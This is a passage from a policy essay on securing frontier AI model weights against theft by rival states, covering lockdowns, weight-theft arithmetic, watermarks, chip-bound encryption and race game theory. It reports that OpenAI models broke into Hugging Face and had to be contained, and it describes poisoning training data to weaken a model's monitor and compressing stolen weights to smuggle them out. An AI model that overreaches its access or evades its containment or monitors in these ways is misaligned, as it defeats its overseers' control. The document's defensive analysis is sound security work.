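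Under the draft, a company would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", which run only code the company has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data would make it impractical to copy the weights out even if every other defense failed. Links between buildings would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so one dishonest supplier couldn't expose the traffic.

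A simple calculation illustrates the value of being able to lock down in six months. Suppose the leaders expect the decisive model in 18 months, and think there is an 80 percent chance that it will arrive between 9 and 36 months from now. If an order they give today takes effect in six months, they have about a 98 percent chance of locking down in time. If it takes a year, the chance falls to 77 percent, and if it takes two years, to 30 percent. (These figures assume that the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.)

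Uncertainty about the date also makes waiting less attractive. To have a 90 percent chance of being ready, the project has to be locked down by month 9, so its leaders have to order the lockdown in month 3. If the model would otherwise have arrived in month 18, this lockdown delays it by three months, compared with six months for locking down at once and two for locking down with perfect foresight.

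A lockdown can also undermine a project's advantage in chips. Under the draft, each weight enclave must fit in one facility, and any transfer above the data limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Suppose a project has five data centers, each with as many chips as its rival has in total. If it can't train one model across several of them, its largest training run will be no bigger than the rival's. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work if couriers carried updates between sites daily, but they call this speculative and list it as an open question.

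Governments have started to help with the preparation. In August 2026 NIST released a draft analysis of security gaps in AI data centers, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). IFP, an American think tank, has published a proposal for a national sprint toward SL5. Neither has shortened construction schedules yet.

### OpenAI's hurried lockdown

In the summer of 2026, after some of its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI had to quickly isolate much of its research. It was trying to contain its own models, but some of the measures also make theft harder. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first weeks. The company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked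 each kind of work before resuming it. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run.

OpenAI admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, much of the work on Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might be dangerously good at hacking, still had to be moved to more secure systems. In September, another incident forced the company to suspend its main training for almost two weeks, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026).

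On October 23, OpenAI announced its move to offline environments in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its most advanced models now train with a stored copy of the web. According to Kitson, OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. Anthropic has taken a similar but smaller step by cutting live web access from its internal evaluations. In November, OpenAI still relied on sandboxes (isolated environments) to contain models during research, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

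Gladstone's claim is too strong for network connections. OpenAI made a large change there in about three months, one that many researchers would have found very inconvenient a year earlier. But the change didn't provide new buildings, differently designed chips or better-vetted staff, and the claim seems about right for those. An employee with the right permissions can still steal the weights from a training run that has no internet access.

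Most of the loss came from stopping work. OpenAI's new monitoring, which also looks for data theft, adds only about 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it covers. Even if monitoring increased the example project's total computing needs by that much, a fivefold advantage in chips would still be equivalent to about a 4.2-fold advantage, and the lead would shrink from seven months to a little over six. A project that installed such monitoring early would use the extra computing power for longer but might avoid the sudden halt.

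A finished model is easier to isolate than a research program. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes how companies could use proven technology to build a system for running models today. The design divides the system into separate parts, some joined by devices that let data travel in only one direction. Operators have to work with limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. A government could probably accept these limits for emergency response or intelligence work, but researchers who change their code every hour could not.

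### What a lockdown does to safety research

Dan Braun, a researcher at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argued in 2025 that many people in the field greatly underestimate how much strict security slows research. He thinks safety research may suffer even more than work on making models more capable. Nobody has a general theory of how to make AI safe, so most safety researchers experiment on the most capable model they can get, trying different kinds of safety training and looking for holes in the systems that monitor it. Giving many people this access makes the model easier to steal.

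Interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, is especially hard to do under a lockdown. Researchers often need to export a lot of data from an experiment, which might reveal too much about the weights. The SL5 draft puts this research inside the weight enclaves, so the company would have to test and sign each new piece of code before running it. A researcher who normally tries ten versions of a script in a day might be able to try only one.

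Braun also describes many smaller burdens. Researchers wait for someone to approve an experiment or unlock their workspace after a false alarm. They can discuss ideas with fewer colleagues and see fewer results from other teams. They may also have to work without the newest model's help, a restriction that will matter more once that model is as good at research as they are. Staff who run into obstacles all day may lose some of their enthusiasm for the mission.

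Braun still favors strict security, and thinks these drawbacks are minor for anyone building a technology that could do extreme harm. He thinks companies are at least several years from even a minimal version of SL5, partly because good habits take time to learn. He expects that a security team that announced the new rules all at once would be overwhelmed by requests for exceptions.

A timed lockdown imposes the worst of these restrictions in the months when safety researchers first have the model they most need to study. The project can reduce the disruption by moving safety work into the secure systems first, as OpenAI did with its safety and alignment workloads. It can also build the tools and rehearse the experiments beforehand on a weaker model. Neither step would fully offset the slowdown, so the project should add the expected delay in safety research to its schedule.

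*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that AI companies start with their riskiest models instead of waiting for a date. They would first strengthen security around internal models that are more dangerous than their best public one, including versions without safety training and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. The essay recommends protecting these models against at least the kind of state operation that SL4 should stop. To identify them, companies would need a full inventory of their internal models, because some versions may never go through a safety evaluation.

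This approach lets a company practice strict security before having to apply it everywhere, and it makes the eventual lockdown less of a shock to staff. But the models that safety researchers use are among the first to be placed under strict security, so some of the drawbacks Braun describes appear sooner.

### What a late lockdown inherits

Rivals who saw everything before the lockdown may have a map of the network, a list of staff and perhaps a spy who passed the vetting years ago. In her talk, Thiergart pointed out that stolen secrets also allow better-informed sabotage. A project that expected early leaks should therefore assume that its old machines are compromised and move the decisive work onto new ones, run by people it has vetted again.

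Braun thinks a well-protected company might be much easier to sabotage than to steal from. The company can limit what leaves an isolated network, but it has to bring in large amounts of data for training. A rival could hide something in that data to weaken the model or the system that monitors it. Thiergart and colleagues would hold outside data in a separate area for automated checks and human review, but they admit the best available checks don't work reliably against sophisticated attackers.

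A lockdown that keeps out everyone except the leading spy agencies can still be worthwhile. Braun notes that these agencies don't want terrorists to have powerful AI either, so they may guard what they steal. The lockdown would therefore limit misuse, though it wouldn't preserve the lead over the states those agencies serve.

### Protections that stay with the model or the chips

A lockdown protects only what hasn't already gotten out. The other protections are meant to make a stolen model less useful, expose the theft, or restrict the chips a thief could use. The ratings below are judgments of how well each protection would work against a capable state.

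| Protection | What it does to a thief | If the thief knows the design |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slows the theft | Still works |
| Weights that are harder to compress | Slows the theft slightly | Probably still works |
| Weights that keep changing form | Slows the theft | Much weaker |
| Watermarks in the weights | Prove the theft, if the owner can examine the copy | Work only while the positions of the marks stay secret |
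| Weights encrypted for particular chips | Prevents use | Still works while the chips keep their keys |
| Location checks on chips | Expose smuggled chips, which may slow use | Still work while the chips keep their keys |
| Safeguards that resist retraining | Slow some harmful uses | Weaker, because the thief can practice on its own copy |
| Altered answers to suspected copiers | Slow distillation | Fail if the thief also has the weights |

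### How compression helps a thief

The size of the weights is one of the defender's main advantages, but a thief can shrink the file. Developers usually compress a model to run it more cheaply, so the compressed version has to work immediately. A thief can compress it much further and repair the damage later with some extra training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that this could shrink a model 16- to 100-fold.

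They consider a thief who has broken into the servers that run a model and smuggles the weights out inside their ordinary traffic. If the file has size *M*, the thief compresses it by a factor of *k* and can hide an amount *R* in the traffic each day, the theft takes

*T* = *M* / (*k* · *R*)

days. If the defender has a probability *p* of noticing on any given day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The table uses the paper's assumptions for a 3.6-terabyte model, including a 0.1 percent chance of detection per day.

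| What the servers send to users | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 16 years; 0.2 percent chance of success | 6 months; 83 percent |
| Text and images | 4 months; 89 percent | 4 days; over 99 percent |

Better monitoring helps most when the theft is slow. If the defender had a 1 percent chance of noticing each day, the six-month theft would succeed about 15 percent of the time and the four-day theft 96 percent of the time. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a language model's servers separate from those that assemble images, sound and video for users. The servers that hold the weights could then have a much tighter limit on what they send out, which would constrain even a thief who knew about it.

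The compression results are less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, 16-fold compression followed by repair lowered the score on a test of general knowledge from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. The repair used about a billion tokens, compared with 7 trillion in the original training. But a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about tenfold compression, though it got much less repair. The highest estimates are based on how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, without a full test of its abilities.

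In the earlier example of a thief sending 2 terabytes through a very narrow channel, even 16-fold compression would cut the time from more than eight years to about six months. Security teams therefore shouldn't base their limits on the file's full size.

### Three defenses for the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tested three ways of altering a model's weights to hinder such a thief. They first retrained a small model to make its weights less similar to one another, and therefore harder to compress. This made compression only 3 to 10 percent less effective, which would lengthen a four-day theft by less than half a day.

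The second defense keeps changing the form of the weights without changing how the model behaves. Pieces stolen on different days should then not fit together. But a thief who knows the method can convert the pieces to a common form. The researchers recovered one layer of a model easily this way, but found recovering the whole model much harder. The defense could therefore make a thief do some extra work, but a rival with full visibility would have the code that makes the changes and probably a record of them.

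Watermarking did best. The researchers very slightly changed randomly chosen weights to hide a 128-bit message, long enough to record when and where that copy of the model was stored. Marking the layer they tested took a tenth of a second on one chip. They then retrained the model on 1.2 million tokens and could still read the message without errors.

That test was fairly gentle. Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark, and their compressed model needed about 800 times as much retraining to repair. A thief who knew which weights carried the mark could alter them, so the owner would have to keep the list of those weights secret even if everything else leaked. That is easier than hiding the weights themselves, because very few people ever need the list. Someone who stole two copies with different marks could also compare them to find the marked weights.

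A watermark can't stop anyone from using a stolen model. To read it, the owner needs the thief's copy of the weights, which a state is unlikely to hand over. If the model appeared on the open internet, or the owner's government got a copy through its spies, the watermark might show which server had leaked. A company can add watermarks cheaply to each new model, so it may as well do so, but they shouldn't change its estimate of what rivals can do.

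### Tying a model to its chips

Encryption could make a stolen copy of the weights useless. A company would store and move the weights only in encrypted form, and each approved chip would hold a secret key that never leaves it. Before receiving the weights, the chip would prove its identity and show that it is running approved software. It would decrypt the weights inside itself and encrypt anything the rest of the computer could read.

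This protection comes closest to providing the key that Kerckhoffs's principle requires. A rival with the encrypted file, the training code and the complete chip design would still be unable to run the model. If some of the keys leak, the company can use different ones for new models.

The chips don't yet meet that standard. According to Thiergart and colleagues, some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor instead of the AI chip itself. Manufacturers also don't promise protection against physical attacks on the hardware. An intruder might also extract the weights by combining several operations that are each permitted. Manufacturers need years to develop better features, so buyers have to press for them while a chip is still being designed.

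Even a perfect chip couldn't protect a copy of the weights that someone took before the company encrypted them, or stop a spy from using the model on approved chips. Customers could still distill the model from its answers. The chip also wouldn't protect training methods, which a rival could use to make an unencrypted model of its own.

If the encryption worked, though, the project could stop assuming that rivals see those weights. That makes encryption the most valuable late protection in principle, but it is also one of the slowest to prepare. A project that wants it for a model in 2029 should already be negotiating with chip designers.

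### Checking where chips are

Location checks are meant to detect chip smuggling. A chip could answer a message from a trusted server by signing it with its secret key, and the server would measure how long the answer took. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. The chip's owner could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer.

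Knowing how this works doesn't help a smuggler without the key, but a state might extract the key from a chip it controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that auditors could check for tampering with potential on-chip features such as location tracking or secure enclaves, the protected areas that could hold such keys. But auditors have to be let into a data center to inspect it, and a smuggler presumably wouldn't let them in.

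A check that only reports a chip's location exposes smuggling after it has happened. Making chips shut down without regular approval could also prevent some use of smuggled ones. A thief could still run a stolen model on chips without these features, such as older or Chinese chips, or rent chips in a permitted country, where they would pass the check. Location checks therefore support the strategy of outpacing rivals on computing power but do little to protect a particular model.

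### Safeguards that survive retraining

A tamper-resistant safeguard stays in place when a thief retrains a stolen model, or makes removal so expensive that the thief might as well train a new model. A developer could try to train the model so that further training on dangerous subjects fails. It could also leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so the thief has to supply the missing knowledge.

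Omitting the material is more promising against a small group than against a state, because a major power has its own data and plenty of virologists, while a terrorist group may have no virologists. Either kind of safeguard would also have to survive the retraining that a thief does after compressing a model. The thief can make many copies and try a different method on each, and the developer can't repair the safeguard in a stolen copy. With the developer's code and test results, the thief could start with the methods that worked best in the developer's tests.

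A project in a race most wants to keep rivals from using its model for AI research, but it needs the model for AI research itself. A safeguard would have to tell the two users apart, and the thief would also get any password or anything else in the stolen code. Tamper-resistant safeguards could therefore make a leak less dangerous to the public without doing much to preserve the project's lead.

### Misleading the copiers

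In September 2026, the American agencies recommended that developers counter distillation by subtly altering their answers to suspected copiers. This could make the copied model worse without letting the copier know it has been noticed.

The developer first has to identify the copiers. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and a detector catches 90 percent of copiers but wrongly flags 1 percent of honest customers. It would flag about 10 honest accounts for every copier, so most altered answers would go to honest customers who had paid for good ones. The developer could reduce this harm by altering answers only when it has strong evidence, but it would then miss more copying.

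A copier can also compare answers from several accounts to spot the alterations. As in the Farewell affair, the deception depends on the thief not knowing about it. A copier who could read the detection code would know which accounts to abandon.

Withholding the model's reasoning and showing only its final answers is more robust. It applies to every customer, so the developer doesn't have to guess who the copiers are, and knowing about the policy doesn't help them get around it. However, honest customers can't check the reasoning either. Neither measure affects a rival that already has the weights, so both are useful mainly against companies that have neither stolen the model nor received it from a state that did.

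## Does being watched by rivals calm the race or make it worse?

Being watched can calm a race if rivals learn only how far a project has got. If they also get its model, the race probably becomes more dangerous, because they can use it to advance further. Under the full-visibility assumption they get both, and the project may see nothing of theirs in return. That weakens deterrence and makes it harder to agree to slow down. One benefit is that a rival who sees everything can tell whether the project is keeping a promise to slow down.

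### The case for letting rivals look

In the online discussion where Levin described a stolen model, one participant disagreed that theft makes a race worse, comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Suppose two countries have equal arsenals but can't see each other's, and each thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other is well ahead. Each builds more weapons to be safe, the other notices, and both build again. If they could count each other's warheads, they might stop. Similarly, a state that suspects its rival has a decisive AI model but can't check has a reason to hurry. The participant guessed that the best outcome might be for the major powers to have access to each other's models.

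Fear of an unseen rival helped start the first nuclear program. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. But good news about a rival doesn't necessarily stop a project already under way. In late 1944 American investigators found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, yet the Manhattan Project carried on, and nearly all its scientists stayed, though the physicist Joseph Rotblat left.

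Another argument for visibility is that a lead is less worth racing for if rivals can easily steal it. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain profit or military advantage by training one, so few would pay to do it. If nobody could steal models, the first company or country to build human-level AI might dominate the rest, so everyone would have a strong reason to race. Better security also makes losing worse, since the loser can no longer take a copy.

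The post also points out a problem with this reasoning. State agencies could almost certainly steal from the leading companies, yet OpenAI raised $40 billion in one funding round. This is probably because investors and governments want different things. A foreign intelligence service that copies a model doesn't take the developer's customers, and a thief with fewer chips would struggle to undercut the developer on price. Theft destroys much of the military value of a lead but leaves most of the commercial value. The risk of theft might make a government less eager to fund a race, but it has done little to discourage companies.

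If models leak but chips don't, even a government might respond by racing to build more data centers instead, since that would be the sensible way to stay ahead.

### Why a model is not like a warhead

Others in the discussion replied that the nuclear comparison fails in important ways. Counting a rival's warheads doesn't give anyone more warheads, but a spy who can inspect a model closely enough to judge it may well be able to copy it. Extra warheads add almost nothing once a country has several thousand, but a state that doesn't use its strong AI model to build a better one could fall badly behind. A model that can do AI research also helps to build its successor, while warheads don't help to build more warheads.

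The participant who had made the comparison agreed that the last point was important, because more of the world's chips would then be working on the next model. But they also expected chips to matter more than weights or methods, which would make AI somewhat more like nuclear weapons.

They also disagreed about how much harm thieves with little money could do. The same participant thought a small group could do little with a stolen model, because any dangerous use would take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power. Someone else answered that getting a recipe for a biological weapon would take very little computing power, and that the thief wouldn't need the model afterward. The case for visibility therefore justifies letting one or two major powers look, but not security so poor that anyone can.

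In principle, a developer could give a rival information about its model without handing the model over, by letting the rival send the model questions. But the rival would need to be sure that it was questioning the developer's strongest model and that nobody had weakened the answers, which is hard to prove without revealing much more. Spies avoid this problem because the developer doesn't choose what they see, but they may also steal the weights.

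### What happens when racers know each other's strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

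A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is enmity. A disaster is worth 0, so at an enmity of 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster. The parameter *μ* measures how much capability matters, relative to skimping on safety, in deciding who wins. When *μ* is small, a team can gain a lot by skimping.

The table applies their formulas to two teams. It shows the chance of a disaster under three assumptions about what the teams know.

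| Enmity | *μ* | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Teams are always safest here when they know nobody's capability, including their own, but real projects know their own abilities, so the last two columns matter more. Sharing information usually makes things worse. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than two teams both being weak. In the table, openness helps only when moderate enmity is combined with a large reward for skimping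 on safety.

In the open case, the winner's level of safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when

*s* = Δ / *e*

so that is the most safety the leader can afford, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, it can choose a safety of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster.

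Under this formula, a theft that halves the lead to 0.15 also halves the leader's safety, which raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 70 percent. But if the loser also expects to steal the winner's AI, losing is less bad, so *e* falls. If *e* halves too, the chance of disaster returns to 40 percent. Theft makes the race safer only if it reduces *e* by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

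For the example project with five times its rival's chips, regular theft of finished models cuts the lead from seven months to about six weeks, or by roughly four-fifths. For theft to calm the race, the harm from losing would have to fall by more than that, so having a copy six weeks late would have to be almost as good as having the model first. That is plausible while AI improves at its ordinary pace, but much less so in a very fast takeoff, when six weeks could contain years of progress. This comparison is only a rough guide because the theoretical model of the race measures a lead in units of capability rather than months.

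Theft may also add teams to the race. With an enmity of 1, a *μ* of 2 and everything public, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 percent.

### When luck matters, openness helps

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, whoever has the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck by adding a number *m*, which they call decisiveness. If two states' net performance differs by *d*, the stronger one wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*md*)), where *e* is about 2.718. With a difference of 0.2, the stronger state wins 60 percent of the time if *m* is 2, and 98 percent of the time if *m* is 20.

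When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart, but both cut safety to win if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge in most of their cases. They also find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser has more influence on safety. A loser with a stolen model has a lot of influence because it can cause an accident of its own.

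It isn't clear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is a further version of an existing one, and much less so when researchers still have to search for something that works. Frontier AI involves both, but companies have improved their models fairly predictably by adding compute, which suggests that a small advantage could matter a lot. If so, AI may be the exception in which openness makes the race worse.

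*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and co-authors, presents a model in which a wide gap between rivals raises the risk if they are bitter enemies and lowers it if they are milder competitors, as Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize it. The paper also finds that a laggard who is only moderately hostile will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Theft is a quick way to catch up, so it could lead a fairly cautious rival to deploy a technology it would otherwise have left alone.

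### Watching somebody stop

The teams in those models make a single choice about safety. Real projects can slow down, see what happens and change their minds, which gives visibility another use. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

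If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both will stop by the point where a firm racing alone would risk more in a disaster than it would gain from further progress. A firm left racing alone past that point would stop too, and its rival knows this, so the rival can safely stop first. If news of a stop travels too slowly, the first firm to stop can't count on the other to follow promptly. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by stopping alone, and if both keep racing, disaster is certain.

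If firms only partly trust each other to behave rationally, detecting each other's moves quickly tempts each to wait until the other has stopped. Some improvement in transparency can therefore make an early stop harder to sustain, before further improvement makes it easier again.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high enough, they can hold themselves to the pace of safety research, even when they are exactly level. So a theft that brings two projects level does not rule out restraint, as long as each can respond to what the other does. Cheating becomes more attractive if a firm can hide its newest model for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

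Both models assume that each firm sees as much as the other. Under the full-visibility assumption, however, the rival sees the project's every move, while the project may learn months later that its rival never slowed down. Both models also leave out the possibility of copying a rival's AI systems, so they cover the benefits of visibility much better than its drawbacks.

A project that is already exposed can at least speak more freely about danger. Ding (2026) argues in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that a laboratory that warns the public about a dangerous capability also reveals its progress, and its rival may speed up. In Ding's model, the most advanced laboratories therefore withhold warnings more often. If rivals have already read the internal test results, withholding a warning mainly leaves defenders uninformed.

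### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose a strategy that relies on states watching each other. They argue that a major power would sabotage a rival's project to build AI that could dominate it, and because each side knows this, neither should try to build such AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

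A state can act against a rival's AI project by spying on it, covertly interfering with a training run, launching open cyberattacks, or physically striking data centers. It would use the milder methods first, starting with spying, because it can't threaten a project it doesn't know about. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that a project could keep a superpower out. Their plan benefits from that weakness, because a project that hid completely might frighten its rival into attacking on suspicion.

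Critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that this would be stable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that states have no clear, universally recognized threshold for sabotage. It also questions whether sabotage could stop a project, and warns that the decision to attack could change suddenly when the stakes are so high and so much is uncertain.

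Full visibility answers the objection about observation, but only for one side. China would know how close an American project was, while the United States might have to guess about China. American spies may also see a lot, but a project's leaders can't count on that. Visibility also doesn't settle how much progress would justify an attack. If a model makes AI research three times as fast in March and four times as fast in May, a rival that can read every test result still has to decide which speedup to act on.

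Sabotage is most effective against chips, the one large advantage that theft leaves in place. Deleting a model achieves little if copies exist elsewhere, and under the full-visibility assumption at least one always does. Destroying chips is far more damaging because factories take years to replace them in large numbers.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone adopted a doctrine, and that the right safeguards could turn this impulse into something more stable. MIRI agrees that the proposal correctly describes how states would feel about a rival's project. The remaining disagreement is over whether the threat would restrain both sides or start a war. The critics seem to have the better case, at least until both sides can see what would provoke an attack and have agreed on it.

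### Stealing the model and stopping its maker

*America's Superintelligence Project* reports a worse possibility that national security professionals described. An American company gets close to superintelligence. China sees this and steals what it needs to reproduce the work. It then sabotages the company in ways that are hard to trace, and gives the stolen technology to its own leading companies to finish.

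A rival's access to the leader's model undermines MAIM's logic. Under MAIM, sabotage delays the leader but doesn't give the saboteur superintelligence, so the saboteur has some reason to prefer a deal. A saboteur that already has the model can hope to win. It also has a reason to let the leader do most of the work and strike as late as possible.

The leader's advantage in chips makes the plan harder to carry out. In Levin's example, a rival with a fifth of the leader's compute would have to delay the leader for 32 months to finish first if it stole the model at the start, or for 16 months if it waited to steal the next one. It could instead destroy four-fifths of the leader's chips, leaving the two sides with equal compute. But it couldn't pass that off as a series of accidents, and the United States could attack Chinese data centers in return. Quietly spoiling training runs would be easier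 to deny, but the rival would have to keep doing it for a long time without anyone finding the cause.

The scenario comes from unnamed experts and has no precedent, so it is best treated as a warning about timing. The danger is greatest when a project is close to finishing, because the rival then has the least work left to do and the most to fear from waiting. The Harrises conclude that any American project should, from the start, be part of an effort to disrupt similar projects abroad, which would give China the same fears.

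### What a waiting period costs

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies began to call for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That November he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

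The outline includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the shorter wait hopelessly inadequate.

Even the longer wait would delay progress by much less than a year. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested a 60-day wait in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and found that it delayed superintelligence by about four months. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because the company keeps using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would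 delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both analyses use the same forecasting model, and all of these estimates are very uncertain.

If a rival steals each new model, the length of the wait determines who gets to use it for research first.

| Length of the leader's wait | If the rival needs two weeks to copy the model | If the rival needs six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Both start together | Leader starts 28 days earlier |
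| 60 days | Rival starts 46 days earlier | Rival starts 18 days earlier |
| 90 days | Rival starts 76 days earlier | Rival starts 48 days earlier |

The rival would have a head start of 48 days but only a fifth of the leader's chips. If AI did all the research, the leader could do the rival's 48 days of work in about ten days once its wait was over. If human researchers still mattered as much as they do in Greenblatt's formula, it would take about 24 days. During the wait, the leader would still be working with its old model. The rival would be faster in that period only if the new model sped up research more than fivefold in the first case, or about twofold in the second.

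The leader's delay also slows a rival that depends on theft, because the rival can't steal a model that doesn't exist yet. The leader therefore gives up less by waiting than it would against a rival that did all its own research. Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down, partly because a steadier pace might prevent the failed training runs and forced pauses that have set OpenAI back by weeks or months. Fewer people would need the new model during the wait, so the leader could also restrict access to it.

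The greater harm is to safety. The wait is meant to give people time to examine a powerful model before it helps build a stronger one. If the rival puts its stolen copy to work at once, the unexamined model will help build its successor anyway, in a laboratory that outside evaluators can't enter. The wait then reduces only the risk from the leader's own project, and the risk from the stolen copy remains.

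### Could the rival agree to wait too?

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so China would probably have to agree to it. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. Being watched helps in this case, because a rival that reads the project's internal messages and records can see that the pause is real.

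Amodei relies less on an agreement. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, his answer is that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills on chip controls. His September essay had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips, but Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports a hostile response from the Chinese government. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

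Theft removes one thing the United States could offer a rival in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* analyzes a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. A laggard that already has the discoveries has no reason to give anything up for them. The United States could still offer chips, but that is the concession Amodei most wants it to withhold.

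Under an agreement, each country would also need a way to check on the other. China could confirm through its spies that American companies were keeping to a 90-day wait, but the United States would need similar access to Chinese laboratories. Amodei's evaluators can work only where a company or government lets them in. Without that access, American leaders would have to judge China's restraint from the models it released, which might be months behind the ones it was using.
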